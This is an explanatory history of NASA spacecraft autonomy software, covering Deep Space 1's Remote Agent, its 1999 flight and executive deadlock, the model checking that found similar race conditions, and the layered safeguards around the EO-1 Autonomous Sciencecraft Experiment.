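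When the executive requested a repair from Livingstone, it also passed along the conditions that the repair had to preserve, because fixing one device could disrupt another. On Deep Space 1, for example, the gimbal that swivelled the engine nozzle and the gimbal that turned the solar panels communicated with the computer through the same electronics board. Switching the board off and on could restore contact with the engine gimbal, but it would also interrupt control of the panels.

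The developers first tried to automate as much as possible. Pell and colleagues report that, once work with ground operators began, the developers added ways for people to command the spacecraft at several levels of detail, correct the agent's picture of the spacecraft's state and follow the agent's work closely. Operators could send single commands, a timed sequence, a finished plan or only goals, or mix these styles. In flight, the agent commanded only the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches, and the planner could choose only orientations that kept the solar panels toward the Sun. Livingstone's model also included some switches that the agent did not command, so that the agent could request an end to the experiment if the power system entered a state outside its scope.

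### One fault from failed command to new plan

A camera switch stuck in the on position tested more of this machinery than any other fault. Like every fault the agent diagnosed in flight, it was simulated. The hardware was healthy, and the engineers fed the agent false readings consistent with the failure.

By design, the response began when the executive tried to turn the camera off at the end of a photography session. If the sensors still read "on", Livingstone reported the most likely explanation, and the executive requested a repair. Livingstone returned an action, such as repeating the command, and checked the result when the executive tried it. The planner had no part in the response up to this point, and the activity still counted as normal because the plan included some slack for retries.

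When the retries ran out, Livingstone reported the switch as permanently stuck. The plan required the camera to be off, and later activities might depend on that, so the executive declared the activity a failure and discarded the rest of the plan. It then put the spacecraft in standby and sent the planner a description of the situation, including the stuck switch. The planner wrote a new plan in which the camera stayed on, and it deducted the camera's power from what the solar panels could supply. The executive then left standby and began to carry out the new plan.

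This standby was much milder than safe mode. The regular flight software treated it as normal operation and did not intervene. But the standby could last as long as the planner needed. Planning took 50 to 90 minutes, so this kind of recovery suited the quiet cruise between planets much better than an orbit insertion. Bernard and colleagues concede that the planner was too slow for problems that need an answer within seconds or a few minutes.

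The original six-day scenario, designed in 1997, included this fault but ended it partway through. In March 1999 the project decided that the agent must not switch the camera off, because of the possible thermal effects. The engineers therefore kept the simulated fault active throughout the two-day run that replaced the six-day scenario. Bernard and colleagues add that the agent only modelled the switch commands and never issued them. The flight tested the replanning and the exchange between the agent's parts without operating a real switch.

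### How the project came to accept it

An agent that can combine commands in new ways has far more possible behaviours than anyone can test, and the testbeds closest to the spacecraft were slow and in heavy demand. The team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them, the Hotbench. It therefore ran most of its tests on cheap machines and kept the flight-like ones for a few essential cases:

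| Testbed | What it consisted of | Speed against real time | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The team's own simulators | 35 times | 269 of the planner, repeated for 6 releases |
| Babybed and Radbed | The team's own simulators, the Radbed with a flight processor | 7 times (Babybed), 1 (Radbed) | More than 300, repeated for 6 releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor and the project's official simulators | 1 | 10, run once |
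| Hotbench | Flight processor and spare flight hardware | 1 | 10, repeated for 2 releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight processor and spare flight hardware | 1 | 2 |

By these figures, fewer than one run in a hundred took place on the last three machines. The developers justified this on the grounds that the agent communicated with the spacecraft through the same interface on every machine. The possible responses were the same, and only their realism differed. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe tests of about 200 variations of the planner's starting state and goals, along with hundreds of likely failures for Livingstone and 20 scenarios for the whole agent. They report that this work uncovered more than 800 bugs in six months. The official log has only 580 problem reports for two years, probably because developers often fixed a bug without filing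 a report.

The interface argument works well for the agent's logic but is weaker for timing, which depends on the processor and everything else running on it. The problem that occurred in flight was a timing problem.

The project could also shut the agent off. A small program in the regular flight software, the RAX manager, carried all messages between the agent and the spacecraft. A single command, either from the ground or from conventional fault protection, made it cut off this communication and stop the agent. A command from the ground took more than five minutes to arrive. Nayak and colleagues say the single-command shutoff was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

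Fault protection could act faster because it was on board. The engineers set the agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than fault protection's, so the agent had the first chance to respond. If the agent did not resolve the fault quickly enough, fault protection would shut the agent down and handle the fault itself.

With this shut-off in place, the team reasoned that the agent could harm the spacecraft only by using up memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing an improper command. To test the first risk, engineers had the agent run a script that deliberately consumed those resources. To guard against the second, specialists for each subsystem reviewed the commands from the planned scenarios, and software checked them against the flight rules, the operating limits that every command must respect. These checks covered the expected runs, so if an unusual fault had led the agent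 to a new sequence, nobody would have reviewed it beforehand.

The operations team held two rehearsals. The first covered the start-up procedure and the opening hours of a simple 12-hour scenario, and the second covered the entire two-day run. Operators were least comfortable with the planner, so the team ran an identical copy on the ground to predict what the onboard planner would do.

From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change to the software. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of testing, and the team had less and less time to repeat those tests. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not matter.

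### Planner failures that depended on three values

For most of 1998 the team generated planner tests from Latin squares, a method that includes every pair of parameter values in at least one test. It requires few tests and worked well on bugs that depend on one or two values. These tests led to most of the 211 planner problem reports filed in that period.

In early 1999 another 22 change requests for the planner came from outside the formal tests. In most of these cases the planner was working correctly but thrashed and failed to find a plan in the time allowed. One case depended on the time needed to start the ion engine, the time left before the next opportunity to photograph asteroids, and the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid.

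A small invented example shows how pairwise tests miss such a case. Suppose that starting the engine takes 10, 20 or 30 minutes, the turn takes 20, 40 or 60, and the photography window opens in 90, 120 or 150. The planner fails only if the start-up and the turn together use up all the time before the window. Nine tests are enough to include every pair of values. In this table, each cell gives the minutes until the window opens:

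| | Turn 20 min | Turn 40 min | Turn 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up 10 min | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| Start-up 20 min | 120 | 150 | 90 |
| Start-up 30 min | 150 | 90 | 120 |

The nine tests include each pair of worst values (slowest start-up with longest turn, slowest start-up with earliest window, and longest turn with earliest window), but never all three together. The planner passes all nine because it fails only when the three coincide, where 30 + 60 = 90. A tester could run all 27 combinations in this example, but the real parameters were continuous. Nayak and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three values would have led directly to the dangerous cases. The test generator did not have that equation because it worked independently of the planner's model.

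The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. Shortening the scenario from six days to two made planning harder because it removed gaps between activities that had often let the planner succeed without undoing a choice.

It was too late to rebuild the whole test suite, so the team redesigned the two-day scenario to avoid the harmful combinations and then focused on varying the time at which a fault might force the agent to replan. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, too many to test individually. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 boundary times at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between those times. Testing every second would have taken about 2,000 times as many tests, although Bernard and colleagues put the reduction at "more than four orders of magnitude".

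The new suite exposed two more bugs. From its results, the team estimated that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of possible start times, or about 14 minutes over the two days, and prepared procedures for that case. The engineers identified the boundaries by hand, and the estimate depends on their having found all of them. Still, 88 tests based on how the planner worked gave the team a failure rate for replanning, which the much larger pairwise campaign had not provided.

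### The flight, 17 to 21 May 1999

The project had reserved three weeks for Remote Agent, starting on 10 May. On 6 May an unrelated anomaly put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid, which left only the week of 17 May. It agreed to skip the 12-hour trial, which was meant to build confidence, and start with the two-day run.

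Telemetry confirmed the start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. Almost at once, the team was surprised by a graph showing that the planner was backtracking much more in its search than it had on the ground the day before, under what everyone believed were the same conditions. The plan turned out to be correct. The team later found that the file of asteroid goals aboard the spacecraft differed from the one on the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

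Bernard and colleagues present this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes, which is fair. They also admit that their own unease resembled critics' objections to autonomy. The incident shows that the testbed and the spacecraft could differ without anyone noticing, even in a file that people could have compared before the flight.

The agent then handled the simulated camera fault, made its new plan, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, people on the ground noticed that the agent had not stopped the engine when it should have. The plan was no longer advancing, though the agent otherwise appeared to be working normally and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then ended the run, which had lasted 29 hours and met about 70% of the objectives.

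By late afternoon the engineers had found the cause, a deadlock in which two threads of the executive each waited for an event from the other. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the agent much of the credit, saying it "provided all the clues" and a list of possible reasons for the bug. The technical reports support a smaller role for the agent. Its telemetry included the messages between its parts, which let the team rule out a cancelled plan or a single missing command, but people noticed the halt and found the flaw. Livingstone's model covered switches, sensors, thrusters and other hardware, but not the executive that had stopped.

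The team prepared a patch and, overnight, a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. Designing the scenario and testing it with the patch on the Papabed took about ten hours. On Wednesday, 19 May, the project accepted the scenario but refused to send the patch because it had not been tested enough, so the second run would use software with a known flaw.

The project considered another deadlock very unlikely, based on experience with the testbeds. That experience was weak evidence, because the bug had appeared on the first run in space after what JPL reports as about 3,000 runs on the ground without it. Running the agent again without a patch was still reasonable, because the first halt had done no damage, the new run was short, a single command could end it, and the team had a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if the agent stopped again. An insufficiently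 tested patch might have introduced a failure with none of these limits.

The second run began at about 7:15 a.m. on Friday, 21 May. While starting the ion engine, the agent did not receive a message confirming one of the steps. Nayak and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, say the agent correctly stopped commanding the start-up. Bernard and colleagues add that its estimate of the engine's state then differed from the real one. The difference happened to be harmless, and the cause of the lost message remained unknown. The team had known that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Sending the readings periodically would have avoided the problem, but the team had considered this outside the experiment's scope.

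The agent then handled the three remaining simulated faults. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, attributed a false reading to a failed sensor instead of the device it was monitoring, and switched to a different set of thrusters when one stuck. In the thruster case, Livingstone could not determine which of two valves had stuck, but the same change of control mode worked for either. The run ended after about six hours, and the developers announced that they had met 100% of their objectives.

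### What four simulated faults can support

The claim that Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives is accurate for the objectives as the team had written them. The agent had to produce a plan aboard the spacecraft, replan after a simulated failure, and show that it could detect a failure and recover from it. Doing each of these once was enough. Meeting the objectives showed for the first time that a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program could together run a spacecraft on its own slow processor, alongside conventional flight software.

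Four faults are too few to estimate reliably how often the agent would respond correctly. Even if they had been a random sample, an agent that was right only 47% of the time would still handle all four correctly about once in 20 attempts (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). In fact, the engineers chose faults that their model covered and rehearsed the agent's responses on the ground.

The unplanned events are more informative because nobody had prepared the agent for them. The planner coped with the unexpected asteroid goals. The agent did not report the deadlock, and people had to deal with it. After the lost message, the agent continued with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, which did no harm, largely by luck.

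The problems that Bernard and colleagues report give reason to doubt their conclusion that engineers can build up confidence in complex behaviour from confidence in each component. The deadlock arose between two threads, the message disappeared somewhere between the flight software and the agent's interface to it, and the planner's failures came from combinations of values that were harmless separately. Bernard and colleagues also say that the agent's behaviour is as predictable, within limits, as that of conventional fault protection, but they later acknowledge that no method yet existed for characterising what it would do in a new situation. This made it difficult to specify the limits within which it would act correctly.

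They concluded that the reusable programs should be separated from the models of a particular spacecraft. Most testing had concentrated on the models, on the assumption that this would exercise the programs too. After the deadlock, they recommended checking the programs thoroughly with formal methods, which use mathematics to examine a program's possible behaviours. This would be expensive, but several missions could share the cost because the programs would stay the same.

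### What later missions took up

Remote Agent shared NASA's 1999 Software of the Year award. In JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award*, Nayak predicted that existing ground teams would be able to operate many more missions. Bernard and colleagues list planned or possible uses on a Mars lander in 2003, a group of spacecraft forming a space telescope, planetary rovers and two experimental space planes. EO-1 later carried both an agent that planned its observations and a new version of Livingstone, but without the link between diagnosis and repair that had let Remote Agent respond to the stuck switch. Kurien and Moreno reported that no project adopted Livingstone for operations.

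In *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), Ron Garret, who led the development of one of the agent's main components, calls the flight a technological success but a "political disaster". He considers it the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since, and an example of how hard it is to bring new technology into a large bureaucracy. His claim is too broad, since EO-1's agent chose and commanded observations in Earth orbit. It is more plausible for probes to other planets, though it remains one participant's judgement.

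Part of the resistance concerned the programming language. Remote Agent was written in Lisp, which was common in AI research, while the rest of the flight software used C. In recollections that Lemonodor (2002) reproduces, Garret describes constant opposition to flying Lisp and says the team tried to rewrite the planner in C++ but gave up after a year. In his 2002 essay *Lisping at JPL*, he says that being able to type expressions to the program while it ran on the spacecraft was invaluable for finding the deadlock. His recollection that the team also fixed the deadlock during the flight conflicts with the reports that the patch was refused. By early 2000 the team had rewritten the planner and Livingstone in C++ and expected to have the executive in C by the end of the year, so the language can't account for the lack of later use.

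Bernard and colleagues describe other obstacles that a rewrite would not remove. Only one or two people knew how to write the list of goals, which they call a "black art". Knowledge of each subsystem was split among the planner, executive and Livingstone groups, so an engineer who wanted to know how the agent controlled the camera had to ask three people. Spacecraft requirements kept changing until late in the project, and each change to a model meant repeating tests, so the team sometimes left the model unchanged and restricted operations instead. A mission that adopted the agent would have had to take on this work, and nobody had yet measured how much the agent would save.

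## The Deep Space 1 deadlock and what model checking found

The deadlock that stopped Remote Agent on 18 May 1999 came from a race condition, an error whose effect depends on the order in which concurrent tasks take their steps. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had used model checking to find an error of the same form in another part of the agent's executive. In model checking, a program explores every state that software, or a simplified model of it, can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes that study and a second one they carried out within days of the halt.

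### How a task can miss a signal

The 1997 error was in a task that the developers called a daemon, which monitored the conditions that the executive locked for its other tasks, such as the camera being on. A lock table recorded which task had reserved which condition, and a separate database recorded which conditions actually held aboard the spacecraft. When a locked condition failed, the daemon was supposed to interrupt the tasks that depended on it.

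The daemon was normally asleep. Any change to the lock table or the database counted as an event and sent a signal to wake it. Without the Lisp notation, the published loop works like this:

1. Compare the lock table with the database and repair any inconsistency.
2. Test whether the event counter has changed since the last pass.
3. If it has not, sleep until the next signal.
4. Go back to step 1.

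The developers had foreseen that an event might occur while the daemon was busy with step 1. Every event therefore increased a counter, and step 2 checked it. But they left a gap between steps 2 and 3. A signal wakes only a task that is already asleep, and the executive did not save signals for later. Suppose the counter stands at 7 and a condition fails just as the daemon is about to sleep:

| | Harmless order | Harmful order |
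|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daemon compares table and database and finds no inconsistency | The same |
| 2 | The daemon tests the counter, which is still 7 | The same |
| 3 | The daemon goes to sleep | The condition fails, the counter rises to 8 and the signal goes out, but the daemon is still awake |
| 4 | The condition fails, the counter rises to 8 and the signal wakes the daemon | The daemon goes to sleep |
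| 5 | The daemon interrupts the affected tasks | The daemon stays asleep and the affected tasks keep running |

In the harmful order, the counter contains the evidence of the event, but the daemon will not read it again until another signal arrives.

The researchers proposed putting the test and the wait into a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt, so that an event could no longer arrive between them. If an event arrives before the test, the counter reads 8 and the daemon makes another pass. If it arrives after the daemon has started waiting, the signal wakes the daemon.

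The code that failed in flight had the same test followed by the same wait, but missing a signal had a worse consequence. After a missed signal, the 1997 daemon would wake at any later event. In the flight code, task A waited for an event from task B and then sent one back, which B needed before it could send its next event. If A missed a signal from B, no later event could come, because B was waiting for A.

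A backup computer running the same program would not have been much protection. Pecheur points out in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that hardware fails through wear or damage, but software fails almost entirely through design errors, which every copy shares.

### The 1997 study

Ordinary tests rarely expose such a gap because testers do not control the order of the steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two tasks of twenty steps each in about 138 billion. A program may pass a test and then fail it on the next run, since the same inputs can lead to a different order.

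A model checker controls the order in which tasks take their steps. Starting from the initial state, it tries each possible next step in turn, backing up after each one to try another. It also records the states it has visited so that it doesn't explore them again, which saves most of the work. In the ten-step example, each task can be at one of 11 positions, so the 184,756 orders pass through only 121 combinations of positions, although the values of the variables multiply the number of states.

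Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, formally define a model as a set of states S, a set of initial states S₀ ⊆ S, a transition relation → ⊆ S × S, and a labelling that lists which simple statements are true in each state. A check either shows that the property holds in the whole model, finds a violation, or runs out of time or memory and leaves the question open. If the checker finds a violation, it supplies a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. Engineers then have to work out whether the mistake is in the design, in the model or in the way they wrote the property.

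In April and May 1997, the Ames researchers applied a model checker called SPIN to the core services of the executive, a study that Havelund, Lowry and Penix (2001) later published as *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in Promela, SPIN's own language. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. The researchers then stated two properties:

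- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it ends, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it.

In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, the second property has the form

□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula sets no deadline, so a daemon that reacted a week late would satisfy it. The missed signal violates it because, if no other event follows, the daemon never reacts.

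SPIN explored 3,000 to 200,000 states in different versions of the model, which took 0.5 to 20 seconds and 2 to 7 megabytes of memory. The work uncovered five errors. Three, including the missed signal, violated the second property. One made some code run twice, which only wasted time. The remaining error violated the first property. The developers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the release itself. If the daemon interrupted a task during the release, the task ended with its lock still in place.

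The executive's developers thought testing would probably not have found these errors. But finding them through model checking took weeks of work, mostly to prepare a model that SPIN could check in seconds. Havelund and colleagues put the modelling at about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the verification at about one more week. Pecheur gives 1.5 work-months for the modelling, which is closer to their figure for calendar time than to their figure for labour.

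### A weekend search after the flight

The error that halted the agent had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. If the flight had been like the 3,000 or so ground runs, the chance of a deadlock would have been below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But Havelund and colleagues explain that task scheduling is highly sensitive to the operating environment, including what else is running on the processor. The ground runs were therefore not a fair sample of what would happen in flight.

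On Friday, 21 May, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames researchers the executive's source code without telling them where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The researchers decided to finish before the team came back from JPL on Monday. They had no contact with the people who had debugged the agent, but they knew that the failure involved a "handshaking" exchange between a planner process and an executive process.

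Some of the researchers read the code and extracted about 700 lines that looked questionable. On Saturday afternoon they passed these lines to their colleagues, explaining the data structures but not what they suspected. The colleagues spent most of their time trying to understand the code, and by Sunday morning they had a short, abstract model of it in Java. They translated the model into Promela, SPIN's input language, using Java PathFinder, which the group had developed because the modelling in 1997 had taken so long. SPIN found a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight.

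This shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected race, but is weaker evidence that the checker would have found this race without help. Researchers on both sides of the exercise recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably. Writing the Java model took about two hours, or three by Pecheur's account, because people had already reduced the problem to two tasks and their events.

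The researchers also simplified the model's event counter. A counter that can grow forever creates infinitely many states, so they made theirs return to zero after two. They had not proved that every error would still appear in the simplified model. If three events arrived in a row, the counter would return to its old value and the model would behave as if none had occurred.

The group later built a tool that could make such a simplification safely. It replaced the counters with true-or-false variables, such as "the task's stored count equals the event's count". If this variable is true before an event arrives, it must be false afterwards. Where the tool cannot work out the new value, the model allows both. This can add behaviour the real program does not have, and so produce a false error report, but it does not remove real behaviour.

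### Why the earlier finding did not prevent the halt

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 study did not catch the error. The study was meant to evaluate the technology, and the researchers were not asked to verify the whole agent and did not have the resources to do so. The developers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended.

The paper does not document whether the programmer who wrote the later code knew about the earlier finding, or whether anyone searched the rest of the executive for the same pattern. Most likely, the team corrected the error where the researchers had found it and treated it as a local mistake. Pecheur does say that the developers fixed the 1997 errors. If they had instead written one shared routine that tested the counter and went to sleep without interruption, later code that called it would have been safe. This is an inference, but the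 weekend search supports part of it, since people who knew the pattern recognised it by reading the code.

The overall quality of the testing is also hard to judge, because the sources count bugs differently. Havelund and colleagues mention 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months on the simpler testbeds, far fewer than either Nayak and colleagues or the official log recorded. The counts cover different periods and machines, and the meaning of "bug" may differ too. We can't tell from any of these totals what share of the errors the tests missed.

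### Checking Livingstone's models

Livingstone's models were much easier to check than the executive because their modes and transitions were already close to the form a model checker takes as input. NASA researchers, working with Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a program that translated the models automatically, without first simplifying them by hand.

The translator produced input for SMV, a symbolic model checker. SMV represents sets of states as logical formulas, whereas SPIN visits states individually. For example, in a system with 50 independent on-off variables, the formula "valve 1 is closed" covers about 560 trillion states, which SMV can process together.

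An engineer could use SMV to check whether a temperature was always high when a certain heater was on, whether the system could reach its normal operating state, or whether it could recover from a given failure. The translator could also generate checks for common modelling mistakes. In each mode of a component, exactly one transition's condition should hold at each step. If two hold, the component has to enter two modes at once, which makes the model inconsistent.

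Developers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on their model of a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. Pecheur, in *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, reports that the model had 10¹⁷ states and that SMV checked it in less than a minute. An enhanced SMV checked a later version, with about 10⁵⁵ states, in minutes. Comparing these counts with SPIN's 200,000 exaggerates SMV's advantage, because the plant could reach any of its states within three transitions. Symbolic methods do well on such broad, shallow models but can perform badly on others.

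Livingstone can misdiagnose a fault even when its model is correct, because its search may stop before it reaches the right explanation, as it did in one test on EO-1. The researchers therefore built Livingstone PathFinder, which runs the real diagnosis program inside a simulation. An engineer writes a script of the commands and faults to consider. The tool injects a fault, compares it with Livingstone's diagnosis, backs up to an earlier state and tries the next possibility, until it has covered every sequence the script allows. The team applied it to a 535-component model of the propellant feed system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle.

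This guided simulation is slower than checking an abstract model, but engineers do not have to wonder whether a reported error came from the translation. However, it can miss errors in Livingstone's model, because by default the simulated spacecraft is a second copy of Livingstone running the same model as the diagnosis. If the model is wrong about how a valve behaves, the simulated valve is wrong in the same way and the two agree. The tool allows a different model for the simulator, which would be a better test.

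### Can the sensors distinguish two faults?

Livingstone may fail to identify a fault because the program is flawed or because the spacecraft lacks the sensors that any program would need. Engineers call a system diagnosable if an ideal diagnosis program could work out what it needs to know from the available commands and readings. Pecheur, with Alessandro Cimatti and Roberto Cavada of the Italian institute IRST, showed how to check diagnosability with a model checker before the spacecraft flies.

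They look for a critical pair, meaning two possible histories with identical commands and readings but with different hidden conditions that the software must be able to distinguish. To find one, they build a twin model, which contains two copies of the same spacecraft. Both copies receive the same commands and must produce the same readings, but their components may be in different states. For two faults F and G, the model checker then tests the property

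□ ¬(F in the first copy ∧ G in the second copy)

Any counterexample is a critical pair, and no diagnosis software, however good, could distinguish the two faults in that situation.

In the invented example of the camera that would not switch off, the twin model has a critical pair if the only instrument is a current sensor. The switch has stuck in one copy and the sensor has frozen in the other, so the sensor reads "on" in both after the command. Adding the camera's status messages separates the two, because the camera with the stuck switch keeps sending them and the other stops. The property has to allow for the one-second wait before the next message is due. If the model also lets the data link fail, a critical pair returns, since a stuck switch with a dead link produces the same readings as a frozen sensor. Engineers must therefore decide how many simultaneous faults they want to distinguish.

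During design, when engineers can still add a sensor, this kind of analysis can reveal pairs of faults such as those in the Land Imager's power component and its sensor on EO-1. Engineers can sometimes leave such a pair alone because one response works for both faults, as with the two thruster valves on Deep Space 1.

In the worst case, a twin model squares the number of states, so 10¹⁷ becomes 10³⁴. Pecheur nevertheless reports that the checker analysed large Livingstone models of space transportation systems within seconds, by turning the question into one large logical formula and searching for values that make it true.

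### What a successful check leaves open

The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables or parallel processes. Twenty independent components with four modes each have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and each additional component multiplies that by four. Engineers therefore simplify their models, but any simplification can remove the error they are looking for. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that their 1997 model may have omitted errors present in the Lisp code.

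Even a careful model has a fixed size, and Pecheur warns that a property that holds for four components may fail for five. He notes that some people prefer to regard model checking as a way to prove systems wrong. Humphrey and Muñoz, who used SPIN on part of NASA's ICAROUS software for drones, fixed the length of the flight plan at six. They argue that the logic does not change with the length. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on their understanding of the code, because SPIN checked only that length.

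A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022) defines formal methods as attempts to prove specific properties of software. Neither property from 1997 required the planner to find a plan in time or the executive to recover from a lost message, and Remote Agent had trouble with both. SPIN and SMV also checked only the order of events, not how long they took. If software continues to learn in flight, a check before launch covers only the version that the engineers checked.

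Testing has to cover what the model leaves out, such as the interfaces to real hardware. But it could not replace model checking for finding the deadlock, which occurred only when steps ran in an order that no tester had thought to set up.

### Flight software in 2025 and 2026

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center want to use model checking in the first weeks of a spacecraft's design. In *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*, Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025) built a model of how a satellite switches between modes and made it possible to enlarge the model step by step. They measured how much time and memory several model checkers needed to find deadlocks and livelocks (tasks that keep running but make no progress). The centre's design sessions last about four hours, so a check is useful only if it is fast. Translation into each checker's language is automatic, which avoids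 the weeks of manual modelling that the 1997 study required.

Chrszon and colleagues call their results promising. However, their method assumes that the finished satellite will never enter a forbidden combination of states, such as unfolding its solar panels inside the rocket, and it deletes those combinations before the search begins. A successful check therefore does not show that the flight software prevents them.

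Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown drones with monitors whose code they had formally verified. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The monitors ran as an application in the core Flight System, NASA's open-source framework for flight software. The proof established that the generated C code was correct. Randomised tests provided part of the evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

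The most ambitious plans were for Gateway, NASA's proposed space station near the Moon. Its control software was to run the station when no crew was aboard and the ground was not in control. Badger (2026), in *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, says the design included assume-guarantee contracts, which specify how each part must behave as long as its inputs meet stated conditions. She also planned to use model checking during operations to understand how the station would respond to commands from the ground.

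The Gateway team decided against model checking, however, for the important task of validating the station's timelines. These are long schedules with branches and parallel activities, which people on the ground would validate before sending them to the station. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) say in their slides that model checking gives complete coverage, but that the timelines could produce too many states. The team instead chose a fast simulation that jumps from event to event, with random start times, durations and command failures. The program R2U2 checks the events of each run against the contracts, and the team planned to add a few runs on the actual flight software.

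Random runs can miss rare harmful combinations, as the Deep Space 1 tests did. If a harmful combination occurs once in 100,000 runs, 10,000 runs have only about a 10% chance of including it. Dabney and colleagues partly address this by letting engineers add unusual values by hand, each with its own small probability, but that helps only with cases someone has thought of.

The team reported that generating the runs and checking them with R2U2 worked. In March 2026, however, NASA paused Gateway in its current form, according to Antena 3's *NASA renunță la stația orbitală lunară și vrea să construiască o bază*. By August, the agency and Northrop Grumman were reusing parts of it for Moon base demonstration missions, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026). The station's control software has therefore not flown, and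 nobody knows what errors these checks would have missed.

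## Agents in Earth orbit behind layers of safeguards: the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment and ASTRA

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) was the agent that ran alongside Livingstone 2 on the satellite EO-1. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began testing parts of it in orbit in 2003, and from January 2005 it ran around the clock as the satellite's main operations system. Unlike Remote Agent, ASE ran for years, so its record includes the ordinary mistakes and repairs that a short demonstration can't show.

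ASE photographed volcanoes, floods and ice, analysed the pictures on board and decided what to photograph next. NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* explains that ASE had no autonomous fault protection of its own because the initial budget did not cover it. The satellite's existing software did most of the fault monitoring, but ASE had to recognise when its own commands failed. To keep it from damaging a satellite whose mission had cost more than $100 million, its developers placed several layers of checks between the agent and the hardware.

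### From a picture to a command

*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how the layers worked together. The Hyperion imager records more than 220 spectral bands, but the onboard software could load only 12. For most targets, the software applied simple thresholds to these bands to classify each pixel, for example as cloud, water, ice or hot ground. An active volcano typically appeared in 5 to 30 pixels of a 256-by-1,024-pixel image. If the analysis software found one, it sent the planner a new goal, such as photographing the volcano again on the next pass.

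The planner, called CASPER, added the goal to the existing plan and looked for conflicts, such as two activities that together needed more power than the satellite had. It picked one conflict, tried to remove it by moving, adding or deleting an activity, and repeated this until no conflicts remained. Unlike Remote Agent's planner, CASPER could revise a plan that was already running. Planning a full week in detail would have taken about 224 megabytes of memory, and CASPER had 32, so it kept only a rough plan for the week and worked out the details about six hours ahead.

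The executive, called SCL, expanded each activity into commands. Before sending a command, it checked that the necessary conditions held. It then checked that the satellite had received the command and, later, that the command had taken effect. If a condition did not hold yet, SCL could wait. If an important command failed, SCL could retry it. If the retry also failed, the planner detected that the expected change had not occurred and revised the plan.

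A small program, the bridge, passed the agent's commands to the regular flight software, which treated them like commands from the ground. Operators could cut the agent off by shutting the bridge. The fault protection in the flight software rejected dangerous commands from any source and could put the satellite in safe mode. The agent ran on the data recorder's processor, so it could not take computing time from the main computer.

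The two jobs left to people were calculating when EO-1 would pass over each target and managing the momentum of its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn the satellite). Managing the momentum was complicated because EO-1 had three wheels instead of four.

### One hazard and four checks

If the satellite turned with its instrument covers open, the instruments could end up facing the Sun. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Safe Agents in Space*, list a check against this at each level. The right-hand column adds a way in which each check could fail:

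| Level | Check | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Verify the satellite's orientation whenever covers are open | The agent changes its plan between contacts |
| Planner | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed | Its model is wrong, or the cover does not close as predicted |
| Executive | Does not start a turn if the covers are open | Its rule is wrong, or the cover reading is false |
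| Fault protection | Enters safe mode if the covers are open and the instruments point near the Sun | The cover reading is false, or operators have disabled the check |

Suppose the planner schedules a turn for just after a cover is due to close, but the cover sticks open. The executive reads the cover's state as "open" and does not start the turn. It detects the problem the planner missed because it uses newer information.

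If the cover's sensor had also frozen at "closed", the planner and the executive would both allow the turn, because they use the same telemetry. Fault protection would catch the error only if it relied on a different sensor, and Tran and colleagues do not say which sensor it used.

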